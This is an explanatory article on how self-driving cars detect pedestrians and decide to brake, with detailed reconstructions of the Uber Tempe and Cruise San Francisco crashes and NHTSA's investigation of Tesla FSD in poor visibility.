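# Pedestrian-detection failures in self-driving cars, and whether a car braked for the right reason

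## How a car decides to brake, and what counts as the right cue

A self-driving car can steer, accelerate and brake with little or no human input. Many ordinary cars have a narrower function, automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision seems imminent. Both rely on software that detects people in the road, which fails in two well-known ways. In a miss, the software fails to detect a real hazard in time to act. In a false alarm, it detects a hazard that isn't there, and the car may brake for no reason, which the industry calls phantom braking.

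A car can also fail less obviously, by stopping in the right place at the right time because of something other than the person in front of it. A tester would count the stop as a success, but the car may not stop for the next pedestrian if that other cue is absent.

The Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA), which represents the states' road-safety offices, projects that drivers in the United States struck and killed 6,732 pedestrians in 2025, 7% fewer than the year before (*Pedestrian Traffic Fatalities by State*, 2026). More than three-quarters of pedestrian deaths happen at night. NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, reports 7,080 pedestrian deaths in 2024, or one every 74 minutes (*Pedestrian Safety*).

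### From the sensors to the brakes

For more than two decades, most developers built driving software as a chain of separate modules. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) lists these as sensing, mapping and localisation, perception, prediction, planning and control. In an invented example, a car is travelling at 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres a second. Forty-five metres ahead, a pedestrian is walking toward the car's lane from the right at 1.5 metres a second. She is still 3 metres from the lane.

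A self-driving car detects a pedestrian with up to three kinds of sensor. Cameras record colour and texture, which makes them good for telling a person from a post, but software has to infer distance from the picture. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times the reflections to produce a cloud of points with measured positions. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and closing speed directly, but it captures shape only coarsely. Waymo's robotaxis combine all three, while Tesla's use only cameras.

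In the next step, detection, the software picks out a patch of the image or a clump of lidar points as an object with a position. Classification gives the object a label such as "pedestrian" or "car". In Autoware, an open-source driving system, the detector processes one frame, or sensor snapshot, at a time, and tracking then links the detections across frames. At 10 frames a second, the pedestrian moves 15 centimetres between frames, and the tracker can work out her speed and heading from a few such steps. If detection suddenly drops out, a component of Autoware uses the existing track to keep the object from being lost.

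Prediction extends the track into the future. At her present speed the pedestrian will reach the lane in two seconds. This prediction depends on the label, because a person can turn or stop within a step, unlike a lorry. The planner then chooses a trajectory, which is a planned path given as a series of future positions. In two seconds the car will cover 27.8 metres, leaving 17.2 metres to the pedestrian's path. Braking hard, at 6 metres per second squared, the car needs 13.9² / (2 × 6) = 16.1 metres to stop. So a system that waits until she is in the lane stops with about a metre to spare, and one more frame of delay uses up 1.4 metres, which is more than that margin. A planner that acts on the prediction can start braking at once and needs only about 2.1 metres per second squared, an ordinary firm stop. The control module turns the chosen trajectory into commands for the brakes.

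Autoware recognises traffic lights in a separate branch and sends the result to the planner alongside the list of moving objects. The planner also receives the obstacle points and an occupancy grid, a map of which patches of space have something in them. A person in the road can therefore appear in the planner's input twice, as a labelled pedestrian and as an unlabelled obstacle, so a car of this design could stop for someone it never classified as a person.

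After a crash or a strange stop, the staged design lets engineers check whether the detector found the pedestrian, what label it gave her, where the tracker put her and what path the predictor gave her. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the ability to pinpoint the module that malfunctioned as the main advantage of the modular pipeline. But the logs may not show why the car braked. If a pedestrian appears in the object list 0.2 seconds before a braking command, and the planner was also using the traffic light's state, the order of events doesn't show which of the two caused the braking. The logs also do little to explain why the detector reported a pedestrian, because the detector is usually itself a neural network.

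### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

A detector usually gives each candidate object a confidence score, commonly between 0 and 1, and engineers set a threshold above which the rest of the software treats the object as real. With the threshold at 0.9, the software accepts only clear views of people and misses a half-hidden person at dusk who scores 0.6. Lowering it to 0.5 would include that person, but also some shadows and road signs that score 0.55. For a given detector, changing the threshold trades misses against false alarms. Reducing both requires a better detector or another source of evidence.

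A low threshold for braking makes the car less likely to miss a pedestrian, which can be fatal, but it also causes more false alarms. Braking hard on a clear road can cause a rear-end collision, and false alarms add up quickly because the detector runs so often. A hypothetical detector that works at 10 frames a second processes 36,000 frames in an hour of driving. If it raises one false alarm per 100,000 frames, the car will average 0.36 false alarms an hour, or roughly one every two hours and 47 minutes. A thousand such cars on the road would produce 360 an hour between them.

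The usual remedy is to require several detections in a row before the car acts. If errors are random and independent, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, the chance of two in a row is 1 in 10 billion. This requirement delays the car's response, most of all in conditions where the detector already performs poorly. The table continues the invented example with a real pedestrian, whom the detector finds in only half of the frames, as might happen at night, and a billboard picture of a person that stays in view for five seconds.

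| Detections required in a row | Random false alarms | Average wait for the real pedestrian | Distance covered meanwhile at 50 km/h | Does the billboard get through? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | one every 2.8 hours | 0.2 s | 2.8 m | yes |
| 2 | one every 280,000 hours | 0.6 s | 8.3 m | yes |
| 3 | one every 28 billion hours | 1.4 s | 19.4 m | yes |

Real detectors won't show gains as large as those in the second column. Two frames a tenth of a second apart are nearly the same picture, so an error in one makes an error in the next much more likely. The billboard is the extreme case, because whatever gives the printed figure a high score is present in all 50 frames. The error isn't random, so repetition can't average it out, and requiring three or ten detections only delays the false alarm by a moment. To reject the billboard, the system needs a different kind of evidence, such as lidar points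 that lie on a flat panel beside the road.

### End-to-end models, and models that write a reason

An end-to-end model replaces the chain of modules with one trained network that maps sensor input to a planned path, or directly to steering and acceleration. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe two phases of training. Developers first adjust the network until its output matches what human drivers did in recorded driving, then reward it for things such as larger safety margins and smoother speed changes, with particular attention to rare situations. Tesla moved to this design in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, removing thousands of lines of hand-written rules.

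In the imitation phase, the network is trained to reproduce the driver's actions. The recording shows when a human braked but not necessarily why, so the network can learn to brake in response to anything in the input that regularly accompanied braking.

An investigator examining a purely end-to-end model has the input video, the output path, and a very large set of unlabelled numbers in between. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) lists this lack of interpretability among the significant challenges for such systems, and having fewer components as an advantage. In practice, the contrast between end-to-end and modular systems is less sharp. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that the term "end-to-end" has become overloaded and that many influential systems keep structured intermediate representations, such as object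 queries or maps of occupied space; they are end-to-end because training shapes every part around the final driving behaviour. Some models also learn side tasks like object detection and depth estimation, which *Towards Safer Autonomous Driving in an Open World* (2026) credits with better interpretability. An investigator can at least check whether the model drew a box around the pedestrian. But where separate branches of the network produce the detections and the path, a correct box does not prove that the model took the pedestrian into account when planning the path.

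A vision-language-action model also writes text, often including a stated reason, along with its planned path. NVIDIA's Alpamayo is an openly available example. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), it takes images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt. A language model then writes what NVIDIA calls a Chain of Causation, a passage that links the driving decision to the factors behind it. A second component, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which the software converts into a trajectory.

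The model's written reason may not be what moved the car. *VLADriveBench* (2026) explains that the action component draws on the image features as well as on the model's internal record of the text, so what the camera sees can affect the path without being mentioned in the text. In *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA used reinforcement learning to make the model's reasoning consistent with its driving, but a text that always matched the manoeuvre might still have no effect on it. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) lists interpretability among the clear advantages of these models, which is fair in the sense that they give people something to read. Panda, Maia and colleagues (2026) are rightly more cautious in *What Do They See?*, where they point out that a model can produce a plausible path and a convincing rationale without the correct visual evidence having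 caused either.

Many real cars mix these designs. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that is trained end to end but still produces explicit objects and road elements, and a separate onboard layer that checks the model's trajectories. According to a slide in Tsui's *ML at Waymo* (2026), the outputs by then also included written rationales. NVIDIA pairs its end-to-end model with a conventional rule-based system, and an evaluator switches to the rules when confidence drops. These designs give an investigator more to inspect, but they also allow more than one component to stop the car, so the investigator has to establish which component triggered the braking before asking what the car responded to.

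### The cue that moved the car and the cue that should have

A cue is anything in the input that can change the driving decision. It can be a person or a painted line, or something less obvious, such as a light on the dashboard or the car's own speed a moment ago. The operative cue is the one that actually changed the decision. The correct cue is the one a competent driver would give as the reason to brake in that scene. A distractor is a visible thing that should have no effect on the car, such as a person printed on a billboard.

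A car can stop correctly in the same way for different reasons, so the stop does not show which cue made it brake. Suppose a car stops at the line for a red light while a pedestrian is on the crossing. It may have braked because of the light, the pedestrian, or both. It may also have responded to the brake lights of a car in the next lane, or to the stop line itself, if the drivers in the training recordings nearly always stopped at lines like that one.

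When a car stops at a red light with a pedestrian on the crossing and a neighbouring car braking, the stop alone doesn't show whether it responded to a correct cue. A competent driver would accept the light or the pedestrian as a reason to stop, but not the neighbour's brake lights on their own. Which cue the car used matters when the scene changes. If the light turns green while the pedestrian is still on the crossing, a car that stopped only for the light will drive toward her. One that stopped only for her will correctly wait, but it may later run a red light at an empty crossing.

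Experiments can in principle find out which cue made a car brake. Deciding which cue was the right one requires a judgement about driving, which no measurement inside the network can supply. For example, even if we know that a car slowed because a ball rolled into the street, we need a view about whether children tend to chase balls into the street to say whether the car was right to slow.

A test by the robotaxi developer Motional and researchers at MIT shows that a correct stop can mislead the person in the driver's seat. The researchers had built a module called CW-Net into the learned planner of a test car. It translates the planner's internal state into named concepts, such as "close to cyclist", and the planner's last stage can act only on those concepts. The car consistently stopped when it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that it was responding to the cyclist. *Inside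 the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that the concept display indicated the planner was not basing its decisions on the cyclist, and that follow-up analysis found a backup safety system had stopped the car. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* adds that the planner had chosen a trajectory that would have ended in a collision, and that emergency braking cut in when the car got too close.

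Whether the car braked for the cyclist depends on which of its systems is meant. The backup system quite possibly braked in response to the cyclist, who was certainly the correct cue. The planner did not use the cyclist as a cue at all, so anyone who judged it by the car's record of stops would have credited it with the backup system's braking. This was an early experimental planner with known gaps, so the case doesn't show how often this happens in service.

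### Why an intervention is better evidence than a pattern in the logs

A car's driving logs can show it braking when pedestrians are present even if it isn't responding to them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a car responds to red lights and to nothing else. It approaches 1,000 junctions, half of them with the light at red. People tend to cross when traffic has a red light, so there is a pedestrian on the crossing at 400 of the 500 reds and at only 20 of the 500 greens. The car stops at every red but never stops on its own at a green, so a human has to take over in the 20 cases where a pedestrian is there.

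| | Approaches | Car stopped | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian on the crossing | 420 | 400 | 95% |
| No pedestrian | 580 | 100 | 17% |

On these figures the car looks very attentive to pedestrians. Their presence in fact makes no difference to it whatever.

An analyst could discover this from the 20 green cases by sorting the log by the colour of the light, but only if the log recorded the colour and the analyst already knew to sort by it. A camera image contains many features that nobody recorded, and any of them might be correlated with both the pedestrians and the braking.

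An intervention means changing one thing on purpose, holding the rest fixed, and seeing whether the output changes. On a test track, engineers put a pedestrian dummy on the crossing when the light is green, and the car drives on. They remove the dummy when the light is red, and the car still stops. Because the engineers decide when the dummy is present, its presence is no longer correlated with the red light, waiting traffic, or some feature nobody has thought of. This is why the computer scientist Judea Pearl's hierarchy of causal questions places intervention above observation. But if the car would stop for either the red light or the pedestrian, removing only one of them changes nothing, even though the car responds to both.

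The Motional car kept stopping near a traffic cone, and the operator thought the cone was the problem. The researchers removed the cone and the car still stopped, which showed that the stops did not depend on it. Observing more stops beside the cone could not have shown this. Removing the cone did not reveal what the car was responding to, but according to Tomov, the concept display showed a possible cause, a stopped vehicle ahead that did not exist. He attributes this to the planner's past training data. Since the planner acts only through its concepts, the display is fairly strong evidence about the last step of the decision. Finding out what in the scene triggered the "stopped vehicle" concept would require further changes to the scene.

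Investigators do not always need a test track to check whether a car braked for a pedestrian. In a staged system, they can delete the pedestrian from the list of objects sent to the planner and run the planner again. An end-to-end model may have no such list, so they have to edit the camera image instead. Panda and colleagues do this by removing one object at a time and comparing the new path with the old. The editing takes some care, because it can leave the person's shadow behind or add a smear that was not in the original image. A model such as Alpamayo adds another difficulty, because it builds each path out of random noise and can give two different paths for the same unedited image. The experimenter has to fix the noise or average over many runs, or else a shift in the path may have nothing to do with the pedestrian.

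## Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023: pedestrians the software took for something else

Driving software that works in stages records the output of each stage. After two serious crashes, investigators used those records to work out what the car had responded to. In Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night. In San Francisco on 2 October 2023, another car threw a woman into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a company majority-owned by General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped briefly, then drove on for about 6 metres with her underneath. Both self-driving cars had detected the pedestrian well before they reached her.

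### The Tempe crash, second by second

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the Uber crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself north in the right-hand lane at about 44 mph (71 km/h), with one operator behind the wheel. Herzberg was crossing where there was no crosswalk. She was walking east from the median, so she approached the car's lane from its left.

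The table follows the car's log. "Other" was the software's class for an unknown object, and "static" means the software predicted the object would stay where it was. Each class and path applies until the next row.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Class, and the sensor behind it | Predicted path | The car's plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | No response to her |
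| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No response to her |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No response to her |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left | No response to her |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches several times between vehicle and other (lidar) | Switches between static and along the left lane | At 3.6 s, a plan to slow down for a right turn ahead |
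| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Static; not in the car's path | No response to her |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle (lidar) | Along the next lane to the left | No response to her |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other (lidar) | Static; partly in the car's path | Steer around her, to the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's own lane, fully in its path | Emergency detected; one-second hold on braking begins |
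| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's own lane, fully in its path | Hold ends; alarm sounds; gradual slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | – | Operator turns the wheel, which disengages the system |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The car slowed by more than 4 mph between 3.9 and 0.2 seconds before impact. The log shows that it was slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan the software made 3.6 seconds before impact. At that moment, the software predicted that Herzberg would either stay where she was or travel along the adjacent lane, out of the car's way in both cases. Someone who had only the speed trace might wrongly think that the car had begun to brake slightly for her.

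### How a wrong label produced a wrong path

Uber's software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history (the positions where the sensors had already detected it). The software assigned goals to objects based on their class. A vehicle in a traffic lane, for example, normally got the goal of driving along that lane. An object classed as "other" got no goal, so the software treated it as static and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history to predict its path.

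This happened to Herzberg repeatedly. At 4.2 seconds before impact her class changed from "other" to "vehicle", and without a history the software predicted that the vehicle would stay still. By 3.9 seconds the label had lasted long enough to give her a short history, and the software predicted a vehicle driving up the left lane. The same thing happened with "bicycle" at 2.6 and 2.5 seconds, so a stable label didn't help much when it was wrong. Herzberg was walking east toward the car's lane the whole time. Until the last second and a half, though, the software predicted after each change that she would stay still, and when a "vehicle" or "bicycle" label held, it predicted that she would travel north alongside the car. It didn't predict a path in the car's own lane until the final change, to "bicycle" at 1.2 seconds.

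The lost history affected the plan the software made 1.5 seconds before impact. By then the pedestrian was partly in the car's lane, and the software, which had again classified her as a static unknown object, planned to pass on her right. She was walking from left to right, so the plan directed the car toward the space she was about to enter. Within 0.3 seconds the plan was no longer possible.

The absence of a crosswalk also mattered. The software could classify an object as a pedestrian, but it did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing the road unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the NTSB, it might still have predicted her crossing from her observed movement if it had continuously detected her as a pedestrian, but it never classified her as one.

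The NTSB's explanation for this is not entirely consistent. In one passage it says that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere it says that the system could identify pedestrians, describes classification as depending on the combined sensor data, and mentions crosswalks only in connection with predicting paths. The second account fits the described design better, but it doesn't explain why the lidar data produced "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" in turn. The unusual shape of a person side-on behind a bicycle may have contributed, but the published log contains only the labels.

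### The second without braking

The software first treated the situation as an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as one in which avoiding a collision would require braking harder than 7 metres per second squared or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency, the software held back its braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. It did not alert the operator when the delay began. Uber told investigators it had added the delay, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned about false alarms causing needless extreme manoeuvres.

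Uber had some reason to worry about being hit from behind. In 25 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving its test cars in autonomous mode, another vehicle rear-ended the test car. But that count doesn't separate crashes that followed needless braking from those that followed ordinary stops.

After the one-second delay, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alarm and slow the car gradually. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe. This is why the car didn't brake hard for Herzberg even after the delay ended.

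The deliberate delay mattered less than the seconds lost to wrong predictions. Going by the logged speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. Stopping from 43.2 mph takes nearly 27 metres at 7 metres per second squared, the software's braking limit, so the car could not have stopped in time. The software would also have needed more than a second to reach that limit. A rough calculation suggests that if it had started braking at once, the car would have hit her at between 30 and 35 mph instead of 39, which is still very dangerous.

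Harder braking at that stage might still have saved her. Uber's system switched off the Volvo's own automatic emergency braking in autonomous mode. Volvo simulated the crash with its braking system active and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The system started braking 1.4 seconds before impact. In 17 of the simulations, this slowed the car enough for her to walk clear, and in the other three the car hit her at less than 10 mph. Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so these results are probably optimistic. But the British testing organisation Thatcham Research also drove a standard XC90 at a moving dummy with a bicycle, at the speed of the Tempe car. The XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down a great deal before hitting it.

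If Uber's software had braked hard 1.2 seconds before impact and stopped in time, the encounter would have been counted as a success, or not reported at all. The log would still have recorded the car braking for a bicycle in its own lane, though no cyclist was riding along that lane. The software would have braked for the right object but misclassified it. That error matters because the software used the classification to predict where the pedestrian would go next.

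### The operator, and what Uber changed

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and looked down for about five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond. The agency also blamed Uber's weak safety culture and poor oversight of its operators. About five months earlier, the company had cut the number of operators in each car from two to one.

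When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, its software kept an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object, and could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay, allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact, and left Volvo's emergency braking switched on. It also put a second person back in the car. The company reported no increase in false alarms, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result is weak evidence of how the changes would work at 45 mph.

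Uber also ran the sensor data from the crash through its September 2018 software. By its account, the new version classed Herzberg as a pedestrian 88 metres away, predicted that she would cross, and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier factual report from the same investigation, notes that this version included other changes too. The replay is good evidence that the new software as a whole would have responded better, but it cannot show that keeping the tracking history caused the improvement. Testing that would require running the old software with only that rule changed.

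### San Francisco: correctly classified, then lost

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause of its crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) published both reports, with parts of Exponent's blacked out.

The Cruise car's lidar first detected the pedestrian 38.3 seconds before the car hit her. The software classified her correctly and followed her under a single track number as she walked about the junction. When the lights changed, the Cruise car and a Nissan in the lane to its left pulled away. The woman, who was crossing against the signal, walked across the Cruise car's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her at about 21.7 mph without braking.

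Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reported Exponent's finding that the robotaxi accurately detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan. This is true only until the Nissan hit her. Within a second, as the Nissan carried her on its hood and roof, the robotaxi's classification and tracking of her became intermittent. She landed in the Cruise car's lane 0.78 seconds before it reached her, and the last correct classification came about 0.3 seconds before it reached her.

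About 0.25 seconds before contact, the Cruise software began to brake and steer to the right. Exponent attributes this to the detection of occupied space ahead, so the car was responding to something in its lane that it was no longer reliably identifying as a person. This is an example of the second route to the planner described earlier, in which an obstacle can trigger braking without a label. The car responded far too late, slowing only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph before it hit her.

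Exponent concludes that a human driver would probably not have avoided this first contact. That seems fair, since it allows a driver two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and a little over a second to stop, and the Nissan hit the woman only 2.9 seconds before the Cruise car did. Exponent also says the contact may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan's collision. This is hard to reconcile with its own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the woman entirely. Software that treated a person being hit in the next lane as a reason to brake would have had about two seconds to issue that command.

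The log helps explain why the car did not do this. The software's predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian had become consistent with a collision between them. But when it planned the car's own path, the software checked only whether either of them would cross it. It didn't account for a collision between the two, or for where the woman might end up afterward. Exponent lists this lack of anticipation as a contributing factor.

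### Why the car pulled over with her underneath

Cruise's cars had a separate system for detecting collisions. It estimated which side of the car had been hit and how severe the injury might be, then chose how to stop. After a more serious collision, the car was supposed to make an emergency stop and stay where it was. After a less serious one, it could make an "outermost lane stop", which meant moving out of traffic to the edge of the road. Moving the car is sensible after a minor scrape but very dangerous if somebody is underneath.

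To locate the impact, the system checked the tracks of nearby objects from just before contact. The woman was lying low in front of the car, mostly hidden from the lidar sensors that supplied those tracks. Only one leg was in view, bent up and out toward the next lane. Because the lidar detected little else of her, the software tracked her as being beside the car, so the collision system recorded a side impact and chose the less severe response.

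Exponent rejects the car's failure to keep classifying her as a pedestrian as an explanation for what happened after the impact. The collision system sorted objects only into motor vehicles and everything else, and it treated everything else, including objects it couldn't classify, as it would treat a pedestrian. Even if the car had classified her correctly, it would still have identified the collision as a side impact because it had her position wrong.

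Even then, the car should not have moved, because it had already stopped in the outermost lane. But the stored map mislabelled the edge of that lane, so the software determined that the car still had to pull over. Exponent calls the side-impact error the root cause of the movement and the map error a contributing factor, and says that correcting either one would probably have kept the car in place.

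The first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second. The car then moved off and reached 7.7 mph. The woman's feet and lower legs were visible in the left-side camera the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs, but it neither classified nor tracked them. The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning differently from the others, and the mismatch built up until the software registered a vehicle fault and ordered an immediate stop. The car came to rest 8.8 seconds after it first hit her.

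The car was right to make its last stop, but it stopped for a reason no competent driver would give. Her body may well have caused the wheel mismatch. One of the published camera images shows her leg around the left rear wheel. But the software responded to the mismatch as a mechanical problem, and nothing in Exponent's account suggests that the car would have stopped when it did if the wheel had kept turning normally. Exponent says a human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

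The car had no safety driver. Three weeks after the crash, California suspended Cruise's permits to operate without drivers, partly because the company hadn't told officials about the dragging. A federal safety recall followed. Cruise also fired many of its leaders and then cut 24% of its workforce, according to an analysis of the crash based on the two published reports (Koopman, 2024).

### What investigators could learn from the logs

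The order of events in a log cannot by itself show why a car braked, but the Tempe investigators also had a description of the rules the software followed. If the log records an object as "other", and the rules give "other" objects no goal, then the prediction that the object will stay still follows from the rules, and nobody has to infer it from a pattern across many drives.

The same combination worked in San Francisco. Exponent could trace the pullover to the software's finding of a side impact, and that finding to a track in the wrong position. It could also rule out the lost pedestrian label as the cause, because the collision rules treated unclassified objects the same way as pedestrians. An analyst without access to those rules who noticed that the label disappeared 0.3 seconds before impact would very likely have blamed it.

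This kind of attribution has gaps even when the logs are good. The NTSB warns that its table simplifies path prediction, which drew on many more factors than the table lists. In both crashes, the explanation goes back only as far as a detector's output. Investigators know that the lidar classifier classified Herzberg as a bicycle, but the published material does not show which features led to that classification.

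Investigators also depended on the companies for the data. Uber supplied the NTSB with the log and played back the sensor recordings at the agency's request. The NTSB checked the speeds and other vehicle movements against Volvo's separate recorders, and they agreed, but those recorders had no independent record of how Uber's software had classified Herzberg. At Cruise, Exponent spent several days going through the crash frame by frame in Webviz, the company's own viewing tool. Exponent says it could not guarantee that the material from Cruise was accurate or complete, and that it didn't have time to evaluate every relevant part of the software. Smith (2024) raises a related concern about the law firm's report, which covers Cruise's internal discussions at length but omits those at General Motors, although the firm was working for both companies.

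Still, the full data corrected a serious mistake at Cruise. On the night of the crash, its staff were working from a 14-second video that ended before the car pulled over. Shortly after midnight, the communications team drafted a press statement that the car had come to a complete stop immediately after hitting the woman. At 3:45 a.m., an engineering director who had looked at technical data from the company's remote-assistance centre told colleagues that the car had moved again.

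### The same crashes with an end-to-end model

Part of Cruise's software was already difficult to examine in this way. Its prediction module was a single deep-learning model, trained end to end, that used tracked objects and information about the scene to predict likely paths. Exponent could compare the model's inputs with its outputs, but to explain why it predicted one path and not another, Exponent would have needed to investigate the model itself. This hindered the inquiry only to a limited extent, because the modules before and after it kept their own records.

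A purely end-to-end model may keep no such records. Suppose one had been driving in Tempe and had held its speed until the last second. Investigators could establish from the video and the planned paths that the car had made no plan to avoid Herzberg, but not whether the model had failed to detect her on the dark road or had detected her and predicted that she would wait. Better night-time detection might fix the first fault but not the second.

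If an end-to-end model also produces object labels, an investigator could use them to make a table like the one for Tempe. That table would be weaker evidence than Uber's log, because no known rule would connect the labels to the car's planned path.

An end-to-end model would have no hand-written rule that discards a pedestrian's earlier positions, so it would not necessarily fail the way Uber's software did. But it could learn an equally bad rule from its training data, such as slowing for people only at painted crosswalks, and reading the code would not reveal it. To test for this, investigators would have to edit the crash footage, for instance by adding a crosswalk under Herzberg's feet, and run the model again. They would need the exact version of the network that was in the car and any information it had carried over from earlier frames.

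## Tesla in poor visibility and Waymo near a school: what the public record shows

After the Tempe and San Francisco crashes, investigators published much of what the cars' software had detected and the rules it had followed. NHTSA has since opened investigations of Tesla and Waymo, but far less of this information is public. Both investigations concern hazards that came into view late, hidden by glare, fog or dust in Tesla's case and by stopped cars in Waymo's. A competent driver slows down in such places before anyone appears, so the correct cue for slowing down may be the poor view or a school beside the road.

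### The Tesla investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it and take over when necessary. On 17 October 2024, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of FSD after four reported crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In the worst crash, a 2021 Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian in Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023, according to Green Car Reports. The evaluation covered an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles, according to NHTSA's opening document, *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024).

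On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which Just Auto's *NHTSA steps up Tesla FSD probe* describes as a required step before the agency can pursue a recall. The investigation now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which opened the new stage, counts nine crashes, with one death and one injury, and lists six more recent incidents that the agency still has to analyse. The agency drew seven of the nine crashes from mandatory company reports or the press, two from Tesla, and none from owner complaints.

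NHTSA also redefined the alleged defect between the two stages. In 2024 it was a failure to react appropriately to reduced visibility, but by 2026 it was a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. The newer definition focuses on whether FSD detected in time that its cameras were impaired, and leaves aside whether the car should have slowed down by itself.

### How a car is meant to notice that it cannot see

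An object detector cannot be relied on to flag a poor camera picture. It sends the planner an empty list of objects when the road is clear and empty, and it may send the same list when low sun washes out the picture. The car therefore needs a separate check on picture quality.

Tesla introduced such a check, which NHTSA calls the degradation detection system, when it began dropping radar in favour of cameras alone in mid-2021. Most of what is public about its design comes from the questions in NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter to Tesla dated 2 July 2026. The agency asks about two components, the Legacy Vision Failsafe and the Vision Failsafe Ranker, including how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla trained them on, where it set the cut-off, and how often each was right or wrong. The questions suggest that the components are classifiers, which would score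 camera images for signs of impairment and trigger a response when the score passes the cut-off. The response may be an alert, or FSD may disengage and hand control to the driver.

The cut-off has the same trade-off as the threshold in a pedestrian detector. The car drives into a dust cloud without warning if the cut-off is too strict, but if it is too lax, drivers get alerts on every bright morning and learn to ignore them. NHTSA also asks what Tesla has changed since April 2023 to reduce false braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused more misses.

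An alert also has to come early enough to be useful. If a car is travelling at 60 mph (26.8 metres a second) toward a stationary vehicle that the driver hasn't noticed, and she takes two seconds to respond and then brakes at 6 metres per second squared, she needs about 114 metres to stop. The alert would therefore have to come at least 4.2 seconds before the car would reach the vehicle at its original speed. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD either gave no alert or gave one only immediately before the crash. The agency has asked Tesla for the time from when the obscurity comes into view to the alert, and from the alert to disengagement.

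A 2024 update changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA has asked why. A driver looking away from the screen can't see the alert and no longer hears it, though making it less urgent might make sense if most of the alerts were unnecessary.

A driver who can see sun glare doesn't necessarily know that FSD can't cope with it. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known. The agency has also asked Tesla to justify some public statements, including a post that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions". Tesla can fairly point out that drivers are supposed to be watching the road and can usually see a low sun as well as the cameras can.

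### What it means that FSD lost the vehicle ahead

When NHTSA reviewed Tesla's answers, it found more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD either lost track of a vehicle ahead in its path or never detected it. But NHTSA has published nothing that shows whether FSD ever detected the pedestrian in Rimrock.

If FSD detected a vehicle and then lost it, it could have kept predicting the vehicle's path for a while from its last known position and speed, or slowed down because a car had vanished from the lane. If FSD never detected the vehicle, only the poor picture quality could have prompted it to slow down.

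Even if the vehicle was "never detected", the cause is still unclear. Glare may have erased it from the image, so that no software could have found it there, or it may have been faintly visible and the network missed it. The recorded video could help distinguish these cases. Better training might fix the second problem, while the first calls for a different sensor or a slower car.

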